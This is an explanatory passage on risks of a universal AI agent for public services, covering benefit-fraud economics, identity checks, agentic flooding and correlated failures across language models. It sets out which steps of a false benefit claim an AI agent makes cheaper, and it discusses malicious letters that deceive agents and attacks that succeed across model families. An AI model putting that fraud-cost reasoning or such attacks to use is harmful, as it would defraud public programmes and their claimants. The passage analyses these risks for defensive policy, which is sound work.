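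Australia introduced passkeys for myGov in June 2024, two months before the ombudsman's report, so the report could not measure their effect. Passkeys protect users strongly against phishing, but they could not have stopped criminals from linking a user's records to a different account. They would have been no better at stopping the HMRC fraud, since most of the criminals created logins for people who did not have one.

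Extra checks at the moment of a risky change can cover some of these gaps. Before 2024, a logged-in myGov user could change bank account details without a further security check. Services Australia said it had designed myGov to spare people repeated logins. Yet anyone making the same change with Centrelink by phone first had to confirm the existing details. More than half of the submissions to Australia's tax ombudsman about tax identity fraud described an unauthorised change of bank account, according to IGTO's *Calls for the ATO to improve its administration of taxpayer banking details*.

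Before accepting a different bank account from Joan's agent, the benefits agency could require a new passkey signature. The signature would have to cover the new bank account number, shown on Joan's phone by software the agent does not control. An intruder with only the agent's token could not provide this signature, but one who had opened a false login account in Joan's name could, using the passkey registered to it. Like almost everything else about the login account, this check therefore depends on good identity proofing.

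### People who cannot pass the check

Stronger login checks also keep out some of the people public services are meant to help. Services Australia still accepts secret questions as a second step for people without a mobile phone. It says some customers share a device or use a library computer, and that this matters especially for people with little money. Someone who saved a passkey on a borrowed phone would be unable to use it after returning the phone.

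Canada's revenue agency gave a similar reason for keeping text-message codes despite the commissioner's recommendation to use only strong methods: it wants to serve rural and vulnerable people and those who struggle with newer technology. The commissioner accepted this on condition that the agency tell users about the greater risk. As a result, some of the people who can least afford to lose a payment have the weakest protection for it.

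Security measures do not always make services harder to access. The Canadian agency offers a passcode grid that people can print and use for up to 18 months. At each login the website asks for the contents of three squares, such as B4, so the user needs no phone. A fake site could still ask for the squares, and someone could photograph the grid, but a password stolen from another site would not be enough to open the account.

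Identity proofing can exclude people before they reach the login page. Canada's tax agency lets a person open an account with its own user ID only if they have filed a return for the current or previous tax year. Signing in through a bank requires online banking, and the provincial option covers only British Columbia and Alberta. A young person who has never worked may therefore have fewer ways to register than an established taxpayer, even though they may need a first benefit payment more.

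After the 2020 attacks, both Canadian departments began mailing a security code to the address already in their records. This hinders a criminal in another city, but it would work badly for Joan, who has just moved. The code would go to her old flat, and if her violent former partner still lived there, he would receive it and she would be kept out of her account.

She would need another way to prove who she is, such as an appointment at an office where an official can compare her face with her passport. This costs more than a letter and takes longer than a telephone call. But a government that required every citizen to use one account would have to keep such offices open, because people locked out of that account could not use any service. The offices would also need strict checks, or criminals would impersonate account holders there instead.

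## Benefit fraud at scale

Criminals can take over a claimant's account and steal money the government owes that person, or they can make false claims for money it owes nobody. The largest documented wave of false claims hit American unemployment insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic and probably cost more than $100 billion. The criminals did this without AI agents, since the emergency programmes ended in September 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

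### Fast payments and few checks

In the United States, 53 separate agencies run unemployment insurance under federal rules, one for each state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In March 2020 Congress added three temporary programmes, including Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered self-employed and gig workers, who do not normally qualify. Gene Dodaro, then head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, told a House committee that applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance could at first certify their own eligibility, without any document to show that they had worked or earned anything (*Unemployment Insurance*, 2023).

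The payments were also unusually large. Until the end of July 2020, a second programme added $600 a week to most unemployment benefits, or $6,000 over ten weeks.

Congress had good reason to pay quickly, because millions of people had lost their wages and still had to buy food and pay rent. GAO reviewed 30 studies of expanded unemployment benefits during the pandemic and earlier downturns, and Dodaro reported that the expansions helped stabilise the economy and did little to discourage people from returning to work. He also said most of the pandemic money went to the right people in the right amounts. But the agencies were handling more claims than ever and had little time to examine each one.

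Some claimants lied about their own jobs or income. Others applied with stolen or invented identities, and some government employees misused their positions to get benefits for themselves or others. Officials at the state agencies' national association said that foreign organised crime groups attacked the system relentlessly. Congress created the programme for self-employed workers without requiring claimants to provide evidence of their work, and added that requirement nine months later, in late December 2020.

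Criminals could also use one stolen Social Security number in several states. The rules allowed a person to claim in only one state in any week, but each agency saw what looked like a single ordinary application. The agencies' national association ran a shared database, the Integrity Data Hub, to catch duplicates. In May 2020 the Labor Department strongly recommended that states use it to compare claims, but did not require them to.

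The department's Office of Inspector General (DOL OIG) later commissioned an audit of ten agencies. DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that California and Florida had not adopted the comparison as a routine control, and that Texas could not complete it because of trouble exchanging data with the hub. These gaps made the hub less useful to other states, which could not find a duplicate claim in California if California's claims were missing.

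### How much the criminals took

GAO first estimated the fraud at more than $60 billion. It took the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for ordinary unemployment insurance in 2021 and applied it to all the pandemic spending. Dodaro advised caution with this figure because some fraud is never discovered, which makes the total hard to estimate.

In September 2023, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* replaced the earlier estimate with a more careful one, which puts fraud from April 2020 to May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. Investigators examined a sample of payments and compared them with other federal databases. GAO also used statistical methods to model claims and economic conditions and to fill gaps in the data. The range includes a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the sample was unusual.

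The Labor Department objected that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and criticised the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department had overseen the programmes, so it had an interest in a lower number. Its objection still has some merit, because fraud requires a deliberate lie, and investigators often cannot tell from a payment record whether somebody lied or made a mistake. GAO replied that it had used several data sources and extra checks to allow for this. The department did not dispute that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic.

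Larger figures in political debate often measure something other than fraud. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, cites the Labor Department's 36% improper payment rate for the self-employed workers' programme. Improper payments include honest mistakes and even underpayments, so 36% is not a fraud rate.

By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of what GAO thinks criminals took. One reason they recovered so little is that the work took up state employees' time but the money went back to the federal government, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). Republicans in Congress proposed letting states keep 25% of what they recovered.

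Some of the money may never have reached the criminals. DOL OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an analysis of 6.5 million prepaid cards that states had used to pay benefits. Investigators found $720 million still on unused cards, and states had already moved another $192 million to their unclaimed property funds. The OIG describes the combined $912 million as potentially tied to fraud.

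Prosecutions for pandemic relief fraud have continued for more than five years after the programmes ended. On 1 December 2026, the US Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General announced a penalty for a Boston man who had fraudulently obtained relief money.

### Claims in several states and in dead people's names

The inspector general's staff collected claims data from the states and searched it for four warning signs. *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (Hantz, 2022) reports the results for March 2020 to April 2022. The averages in the last column are calculated from Hantz's totals.

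| Warning sign | Social Security numbers | Benefits paid | Average per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from two or more states | 991,793 | $29.0 billion | $29,200 |
| Suspicious email address | 1,714,188 | $16.3 billion | $9,500 |
| Number of a dead person | 205,766 | $139 million | $680 |

The fourth sign, a federal prisoner's number, accounted for $267 million, but the prison service had declined to provide newer data. The $45.6 billion total counts each payment only once, even if it showed several warning signs.

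A year later, the same office found nearly $1.3 billion in payments on the Social Security numbers of children under 14 and people aged 100 or over (Hantz, *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight*). Software can flag a claim from a nine-year-old using only a date of birth, so at least some of these payments got through because a very simple check was missing.

Hantz calls all these payments potentially fraudulent, and later audits found that states had confirmed only some such payments as fraud. Auditors asked ten state agencies about 181 people whose Social Security numbers appeared in several states. The agencies had paid them $1.6 million and confirmed only 25% of it as fraud. A companion audit, DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), covered 185 claimants with dead people's numbers in ten other states, which had confirmed 52% of $586,782 as fraud.

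Neither percentage can be applied to the whole $45.6 billion, because the inspector general chose states with high payments per flagged claimant instead of sampling at random. The auditors also did not check whether the states' conclusions were right, and the states probably cleared some fraudulent payments. Still, if states confirmed fraud in only about half of the money paid on dead people's numbers, a match that looks conclusive may often be a typing error, an outdated record or a case nobody investigated properly.

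### What identity checks changed

By July 2023, after the first wave of fraud, the federal Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion in grants to states for work that included preventing fraud and recovering money. Officials in several states told GAO they had used some of this money for software to verify claimants.

It is hard to tell how much fraud the identity checks prevented. States introduced them while the emergency programmes were changing and then ending, so a fall in false claims could have several causes. The Labor Department's estimate of improper payments fell from $78.1 billion in the 2021 financial year to $18.9 billion in 2022, but states were also paying out far less, and improper payments rose from 18.9% to 22.2% of spending. Improper payments include errors that identity checks cannot prevent, such as paying somebody who has not looked for work, so the higher rate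 does not mean that the checks failed.

An identity check works best against a thief who has Joan's personal details but not her face or passport. It does not stop someone who uses their own identity but lies about having lost a job. Requiring evidence of past work addressed part of this problem, although claimants could still forge it.

On 17 June 2026, the Labor Department told states to act against fraud or risk losing federal money for running their unemployment programmes. It blamed outdated technology and weak identity verification, among other things. According to the Associated Press report *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026), the department singled out California, Illinois and New York, all run by Democrats, and gave few details. California's governor replied that his state did better than others and blamed lax federal rules from 2020.

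### When a false claim pays

A criminal who files many claims does not need most of them to succeed. If *p* is the chance of getting the money, *V* is the amount and *c* is the cost of making the claim, a claim is profitable on average when

*p* × *V* > *c*

A false claim with a 1% chance of bringing in $5,000 is worth $50 on average. If it costs $200 to prepare, the criminal loses an average of $150 per claim. If the cost falls to $20, the criminal makes an average of $30 per claim, even though the agency still rejects 99 out of 100.

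To break even, a criminal needs a success rate equal to the cost of filing a claim divided by the payout from a successful one. If the payout is $5,000, that rate is 4% when each claim costs $200 to file, but only 0.4% when it costs $20. A fall in filing costs could therefore make fraud profitable even if the agency's checks stayed the same.

Cheap claims also make a fraudster's income more predictable. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of success, a fraudster who spends $2,000 on 100 claims at $20 each has a 37% chance of getting nothing. With 1,000 claims, which few people could prepare by hand, the fraudster spends $20,000, can expect about ten payments and will almost always receive at least one.

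The possibility of prison deters some fraudsters more than others. By January 2023 the inspector general had opened more than 198,000 inquiries into unemployment fraud, which had led to 1,239 indictments or initial charges. Many inquiries were only complaints, and one case can produce several, so the odds of being caught cannot be calculated from these figures. A gang in a country that does not extradite its citizens can probably ignore the threat of American prison, so an agency has to stop it by reducing *p* or raising *c*.

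### Which costs an agent lowers

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists tasks that AI agents could take over from people who deal with government. Agents could explain the rules, find benefits a person has not heard of, fill in forms, gather documents, track deadlines and answer follow-up questions. This would help genuine claimants, but it would also help fraudsters who impersonate a claimant or invent one.

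| Part of a false claim | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|
| Learning which benefits exist and what each requires | Makes it much cheaper |
| Writing a consistent story and filling in the forms | Makes it much cheaper |
| Replying to an agency's questions for weeks | Makes it much cheaper |
| Getting a real person's details | Little, because the criminal still has to buy or steal them |
| Passing a check of a face or passport | Does not remove the check, though other AI tools may help with forgery |
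| Matching the tax office's or employer's records | Does not remove the check |
| Finding a bank account that can receive the money and pass it on | Does not remove the need for one |

An agency that relies on long forms to discourage fraud is therefore the most exposed. An agency that confirms each job loss with the employer is much less exposed, because an agent can't make a real employer confirm a job that never existed. The American programme for self-employed workers began without this check, and many of those workers had no employer to ask.

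A criminal could do all of this with a commercial agent, but a universal government agent could make fraud more profitable in two further ways. It would be free to use, so the government would pay the computing costs of the false claims. It could also raise *V*, because an agent designed to find everything a person is entitled to would do the same for an invented person. If unemployment benefit were worth $5,000 and the agent found another $5,000 in housing and child benefits, the criminal could break even with half the success rate.

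In return, the government could limit each verified person to one open claim per benefit, slow down accounts that behaved like machines, and close all of an invented person's claims once it found one. It could not do this to a criminal who used a commercial agent on separate agency websites. These controls would work only if the identity proofing behind the login stopped criminals from cheaply getting more invented people verified.

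### More requests from honest people

An agent that did the work of claiming would increase honest claims too. Many people never claim benefits they are entitled to, because the forms are too long or they have never heard of the benefit. Some governments have budgeted assuming that these people will not apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

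Schmitz and his co-authors call the resulting surges agentic flooding, which they define as AI agents increasing the number or complexity of requests enough to seriously strain a public service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents, so most of their evidence concerns much simpler systems than a universal agent.

Researchers used AI models to search for cases in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. They started with 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to reduce the work of making a request, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

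Nine of the cases involved benefits and social protection. The largest group, 19 cases, involved courts and legal services. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Most of the people involved seemed to be acting in good faith. In 87% of cases, they used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, which a criminal would need to file thousands of claims with little effort.

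The study cannot show how much of the rise AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in so many places are unlikely to have all made the same mistake independently. That is a reasonable point, but officials read the same news about AI and may all blame AI when their workload grows.

The search was also much better at finding strange letters than false forms. An official may recognise AI writing in a 40-page complaint, but an unemployment claim often consists mainly of names, dates and ticked boxes, and can look the same whether a person or an AI completed it. The lack of evidence for autonomous filing is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

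A surge of honest claims can make fraud easier even if no criminal uses AI. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a week and its staff can examine 5,000. If claims double and staffing stays the same, they can examine only a quarter of the claims instead of half. A false claim is then more likely to get through unread, as many did in 2020.

In earlier surges, governments often made it harder to apply, such as by charging fees or limiting the number of requests. They did so in only 14 of the 84 AI cases, and in 21 they introduced their own AI tools. Schmitz and colleagues expect these barriers to work in most cases, but warn that they mainly deter people who are poor or struggle with technology, and may not deter determined attackers. They prefer digital identity checks, which let an agency limit each person's claims and make honest applications easier by filling in details it already has.

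### Little evidence so far of fraud with AI

In the clearest case Schmitz and colleagues found, people in Brazil tried to get temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. They used AI to forge the evidence, not to run the whole claim. The government responded with better tools for detecting the forgeries.

Other statements are much vaguer. Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer at the watchdog for the US Social Security Administration, was describing a general trend when he said in September 2026 that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). In Federal News Network's *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*, Donald Blersch, an adviser to the technology company Clearspeed, calls it indefensible for agencies to pay first and chase the money later when criminals use AI, and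 recommends better verification tools.

There is little evidence that criminals have used AI agents to claim benefits on a large scale. Investigators may be missing some cases, since they can rarely tell from a claim form how somebody completed it. Another possible explanation is that criminals still find it easier to use stolen data, simple scripts and cheap labour, which were enough in 2020, when the checks were weak. Agents would help criminals more against an agency that requires long, consistent answers and several weeks of correspondence.

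### Finding duplicates across agencies

People who want one official agent can cite pandemic fraud as evidence. Fifty-three agencies each saw part of the fraud, and a central team found patterns they had missed. Weidinger wants agencies to link their data across benefit programmes, including temporary ones that Congress creates in a recession. The temporary ones matter especially because officials design them in a hurry and criminals target them in the first few weeks.

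Detection can be slow without a shared system. The inspector general had to subpoena every state agency, and some data arrived months late, while some files were incomplete or unusable. When the Labor Department sent the resulting lists of suspicious claimants back to the states in April 2021, Mississippi did not open its files on dead people's numbers before the link expired, and Wisconsin said it never received them. The department did not know about either problem because it had not asked states what they did with the lists.

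If every claim went through a single AI agent, one team could compare them before anybody was paid. A second claim on the same identity number would set off an alert within seconds, instead of appearing on a list a year later.

However, a government can compare claims without a shared agent if every agency uses a shared check before it pays. The Integrity Data Hub was supposed to provide that check. By September 2023, 51 of the 53 agencies used the hub in some way, but many sent it only new claims, not later ones from the same people. A consultant's study found that the hub lost much of its value when large states did not contribute data. A universal agent would have the same gap if some people still claimed by post or telephone and nobody added their claims to the comparison.

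There was also no good way to learn from the hub's mistakes. Between March and October 2020, it raised 1,232,628 flags for claims with matching details in several states. The states did not have to report which of these turned out to be fraud, so nobody could tell how accurate the flags were. The Labor Department judged the hub by how many claims it received and flagged, so a system that flagged every claim would have scored very well. In 2022 the watchdog recommended collecting the results, but the department had still not done so by June 2025.

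Good detection could do more to deter criminals than cheap agents do to encourage them. The earlier example of a false claim with a 1% chance of bringing in $5,000 is worth $50 on average. If a new check stopped 95% of the claims that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance would fall to 0.05% and the average value to $2.50, so the claim would lose money even if it cost only $20 to make. Criminals who learned to avoid the check could make a profit again, so investigators would have to keep changing it.

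### Honest people among the suspects

A fraud check that is usually right can still flag many honest people. Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are false. Its check catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, or 9,900 claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

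The check stops 9,500 fraudulent claims, worth $47.5 million if each is for $5,000. It also flags 9,900 honest people, who make up slightly more than half of everyone flagged. An official who knew only that the check was "95% accurate" might treat nearly everyone it flags as a criminal.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 15% of the claims were false, the same check would flag 142,500 fraudulent claimants and 8,500 honest ones, so 94% of those flagged would be guilty. A check that worked well during a wave of fraud would therefore become less reliable as fraud declined, even with the same software, and officials who had come to trust it during the emergency might not notice.

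Another problem with duplicate claims is that one of the claimants may be a victim of identity theft. Suppose a thief claims unemployment benefit in Joan's name in one region, and a week later she really loses her job and claims in another. Comparing the claims shows that they share an identity number, but not which claimant is Joan. If the agency automatically rejects the later claim, it pays the thief and turns Joan away.

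The American audits covered both people who had claimed in several states themselves and people whose numbers thieves had used. In the audit of multistate claims, only 13% of the money that states confirmed as fraud went to people who had filed in several states. The rest involved other kinds of fraud, including stolen identities. The District of Columbia, Iowa and the Virgin Islands decided that none of their flagged claims in the sample were fraudulent. An agency that treated a flag as proof of fraud would have accused all of those claimants.

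A second check can remove most of the mistakes if it uses different evidence. If the agency compared all 19,400 flagged claims with employers' records, and this check had the same error rates as the first, it would flag 9,025 of the frauds again but only 99 of the honest claims. But if both checks relied on the same wrong date of birth, they would make the same mistakes, and the second would mostly add false confidence.

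The second check also takes time, and the person waiting may have no other income. At half an hour per claim, the 19,400 claims would take 9,700 hours, or about five officials working for a year. Finishing in a week would take about 250 officials. Until somebody reached Joan's claim, the agency would have to either pay it and risk paying a thief, or hold the money and risk leaving her unable to pay her rent. It could reduce the harm by paying her a small advance once she proved her identity in person, and by telling her what had caused the flag so that she could correct it.

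## When one fault affects every service at once

If the benefits agency wrongly delays a woman's claim, she can still renew a prescription and register to vote. But if one AI agent handles all her dealings with public services, a fault in it could block all three on the same day. The agent could also keep running and make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone noticed.

Giving each service its own agent would prevent some of these failures but not all, because services can share things other than an agent.

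### Four causes that services can share

Engineers have studied shared failures since at least the 1970s, especially in nuclear power, where a backup pump is useless if the same fault stops both pumps. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause of such a failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic problem, such as a design error. The coupling factor is whatever the machines have in common that exposes them all to that problem, such as the same software, maintenance staff or building.

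Four coupling factors matter most for public services.

| What services share | How they could fail together | Would a separate agent for each service help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | One wording deceives it everywhere, or a new version misreads a common kind of letter | Yes, to the extent that the agents' models fail differently |
| The login or its cryptography | A flaw lets criminals impersonate any user | No, if all the agents accept the same login |
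| The supplier or data centre | A fire, a bankruptcy or an intruder stops the company that runs the agent | Only if the agents run in different places under different companies |
| A rule or an update | Officials enter the wrong income limit, or a programmer releases a faulty change | Only if each agency enters and tests its own rules and changes |

A mistaken rule may be the hardest fault to notice, because nothing has broken and nobody has attacked. An agent given the wrong income limit, for example, would apply it quickly and consistently to every claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. Robodebt happened without a universal agent, and separate agents would not have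 corrected its rule.

### One agent compared with ten

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of breaking any agent it is used against. If ten services share one agent, there is a 2% chance that all ten fail together and a 98% chance that none fail.

If each service has its own agent and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is much higher:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%

When any service fails, it is usually the only one. The chance that two or more fail is 1.6%, that three or more fail is less than one in 1,000, and that all ten fail is 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17.

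Using separate agents replaces a rare national failure with more frequent local ones, though the expected share of services lost is 2% either way. The change is still very valuable if losing ten services at once does more than ten times as much harm as losing one. It may well, because a government can lend staff to one failing service but not to all ten. When only one agent has failed, the other nine agencies can also look for the same attack before it reaches them.

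However, separate agents are worse when one task depends on several services. Joan's move and benefit claim involved five agencies. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one part of her request fails is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, compared with 2% for a shared agent. If one part fails and the others do not depend on it, she still gets most of what she asked for. But if the benefits agency cannot pay her until the tax office confirms her earnings, a failure at either office stops the payment.

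### When failures are only partly independent

Real agents would be neither identical nor fully independent. Engineers often describe the cases in between with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a shared cause. The share that comes from a shared cause is called β. If a component fails at a rate λ, then

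λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Rausand and Lundteigen explain that β is also the probability that a failure in one component is a shared failure. For the attack with a 2% success rate, the model puts the chance of total failure at about β × 2%.

| β | All ten services fail | At least one service fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | Practically 0% | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
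| 1 (one shared agent, or ten identical ones) | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Adding agents does not reduce the shared part. If β is 0.5, the chance of total failure is about 1% whether the government has ten agents or a hundred. The government can reduce that chance only by making each agent less likely to fail or by making the agents have less in common.

The case for separate agents depends on how rarely they fail together. On the same figures, if separate agents had a β of 0.1, a single agent would need to cut its failure rate from 2% to 0.2% to make a total failure equally unlikely. It would then also lose only a tenth as many services on average, so it would be the better choice. If β were 0.5, the single agent would only need to cut its failure rate to 1%, half that of a typical separate agent.

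For industrial equipment, a checklist in an international safety standard gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that control them. An older checklist allows up to 30% in the worst case. These values would probably be too low for agents under attack, because an attacker, unlike ordinary wear, deliberately looks for a weakness that many agents share. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

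The model is also too pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause always makes every component fail. A malicious letter might deceive only six agents out of ten.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

No study has measured β for agents in public services, but several have measured how often different language models are wrong together. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

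Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A government that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less varied errors than one that buys weaker models, but choosing worse agents just for that variety would not be sensible.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that used AI to screen applicants for the same job, which is closer to a decision about benefits. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the employers used one model, they would reject the same 75% of people. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, all 20 would reject only 0.3% of them. When the 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20% of applicants. Using different models reduced these shared rejections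 a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would have. Some of the shared rejections were probably correct, since some applicants were unsuitable.

Newer work supports the finding that models with different brand names can still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked each model 100 open-ended questions many times and used file-compression software to measure how much the answers had in common, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

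The score for shared errors is zero when two models share only as many errors as chance would produce. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and about half that, 0.086, for the pairs with the least similar ones. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors. A government could use a test like this to choose two models that fail differently, without knowing how the companies had trained them. But the relationship between similar patterns and shared errors was fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

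A less convincing figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. This is weak evidence that the models reason alike, because much of the correlation could come from the questions. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors, since both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time.

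#### Voting among several programs

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether variety helps in practice by having AI write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The experiment used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

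In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made the same mistakes. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

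Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the written specification. The same could happen with benefit rules. If the law does not make clear whether a lodger belongs to Joan's household, agents from five suppliers might all misread it the same way. Clarifying the rule would prevent that mistake more reliably than adding a sixth supplier.

Both experiments concerned accidental errors, but models may share vulnerabilities to attack more closely. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different attacks it took to break a whole group of models. The number fell after the researchers trained the models on answers from the same stronger model, which is a common and cheap way to improve a model. The group's resistance also fell faster than that of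 its individual members, so a government that tested each agency's agent separately could miss the growing danger. The study covered attempts to get harmful answers, not instructions hidden in letters, so the effect might be larger or smaller for a public-service agent.

### Estonia's identity cards

The best-documented test of a shared login comes from Estonia, where people use a national identity card to log in to public services and banks and to sign documents. On 30 August 2017, an international team of researchers warned the country's Information System Authority (RIA) of a flaw in cards issued since October 2014, according to RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November*.

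Each Estonian ID card has a chip holding a private key that matches a public one, as with a passkey, and nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one. A fault in software by the chip company Infineon made it possible to do so, as Help Net Security's *Estonia blocks certificates on 760,000 ID cards due to identity theft risk* (2017) explains. In theory, a criminal could then have impersonated the cardholder, signed documents in their name or read their encrypted files, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) puts the number of affected cards at about 800,000, so one supplier's mistake weakened the login of more than half of Estonia's 1.3 million people.

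The government left the cards working while RIA and local companies wrote a software update. People could install it from 25 October, eight weeks after the warning. At midnight on 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. A certificate links a card's key to its owner, so people could not use a suspended card to access online banks or other e-services until they updated it, according to *Important information for ID-card users* (2017), a notice from the Estonian bank LHV.

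By 6 November people had updated 120,000 cards, 92,000 remotely and 28,000 at police service halls, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017). The total was about 330,000 by 8 December and 494,000 by the end of March 2018. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) describes the last figure as 95% of the cards that people used electronically. The government then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards that nobody had updated. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

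Some people kept their access, because cards issued before October 2014 had a different chip and the flaw did not affect Mobile-ID, a separate login that uses a phone's SIM card. ERR News' *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards* reported in September 2017 that the government was advising people to sign up for Mobile-ID. Those who did had another way to log in when the cards stopped working.

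### New weaknesses in widely used cryptography

In Estonia the fault was in one company's software, so cards with another chip were safe. A weakness in the mathematics itself would affect products from every company that relied on it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses were in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

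The companies also said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Those standards use different mathematics, and the American standards agency NIST chose them to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies told the American government promptly, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They intend to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

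Official statements were harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true if attacks are difficult now but likely to become easier, or if the main danger is to secrets that a hostile state would make a great effort to read. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

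Because the joint statement names no algorithm, outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns the logins that governments use. The statement still shows a limit to the protection that separate agents can give. A login service cryptographically signs the access tokens that agents show to agencies. If a criminal could forge that signature, they could make a token for any citizen without stealing anything. Using a separate agent for each of ten agencies would give no protection if all ten accepted the forged tokens. The government would need a list of every system that used the weak algorithm and a way to replace it quickly.

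### Whether one system is quicker to repair

People who favour a single agent can reply that a central team can repair a shared fault once for everyone. Estonia's experience partly supports this. RIA and its partners wrote one update for hundreds of thousands of cards and did not have to replace them. The government could also suspend every vulnerable card at once, without persuading forty agencies to act.

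But more than a third of the cards in electronic use still lacked the update five weeks after the suspension, assuming that 494,000 cards were 95% of the total, which would be about 520,000. The government also had eight weeks to prepare because researchers found the flaw and reported it privately. If criminals had found it first, the government might have had to suspend the cards before it had an update to offer.

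A universal agent would be easier to repair than a card in somebody's wallet. Its software runs on computers that the government or its supplier controls, so a correction could reach every user within minutes. This would clearly help with a programming error or a wrong income limit. A change of cryptography would also be easier with one agent to update instead of forty, although the agencies' own systems and citizens' phones might still need updates.

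The advantage is smaller when a malicious letter deceives the model, because developers don't know how to remove that weakness completely. A central team could quickly switch off the tool for changing bank accounts, but honest users would lose it too.

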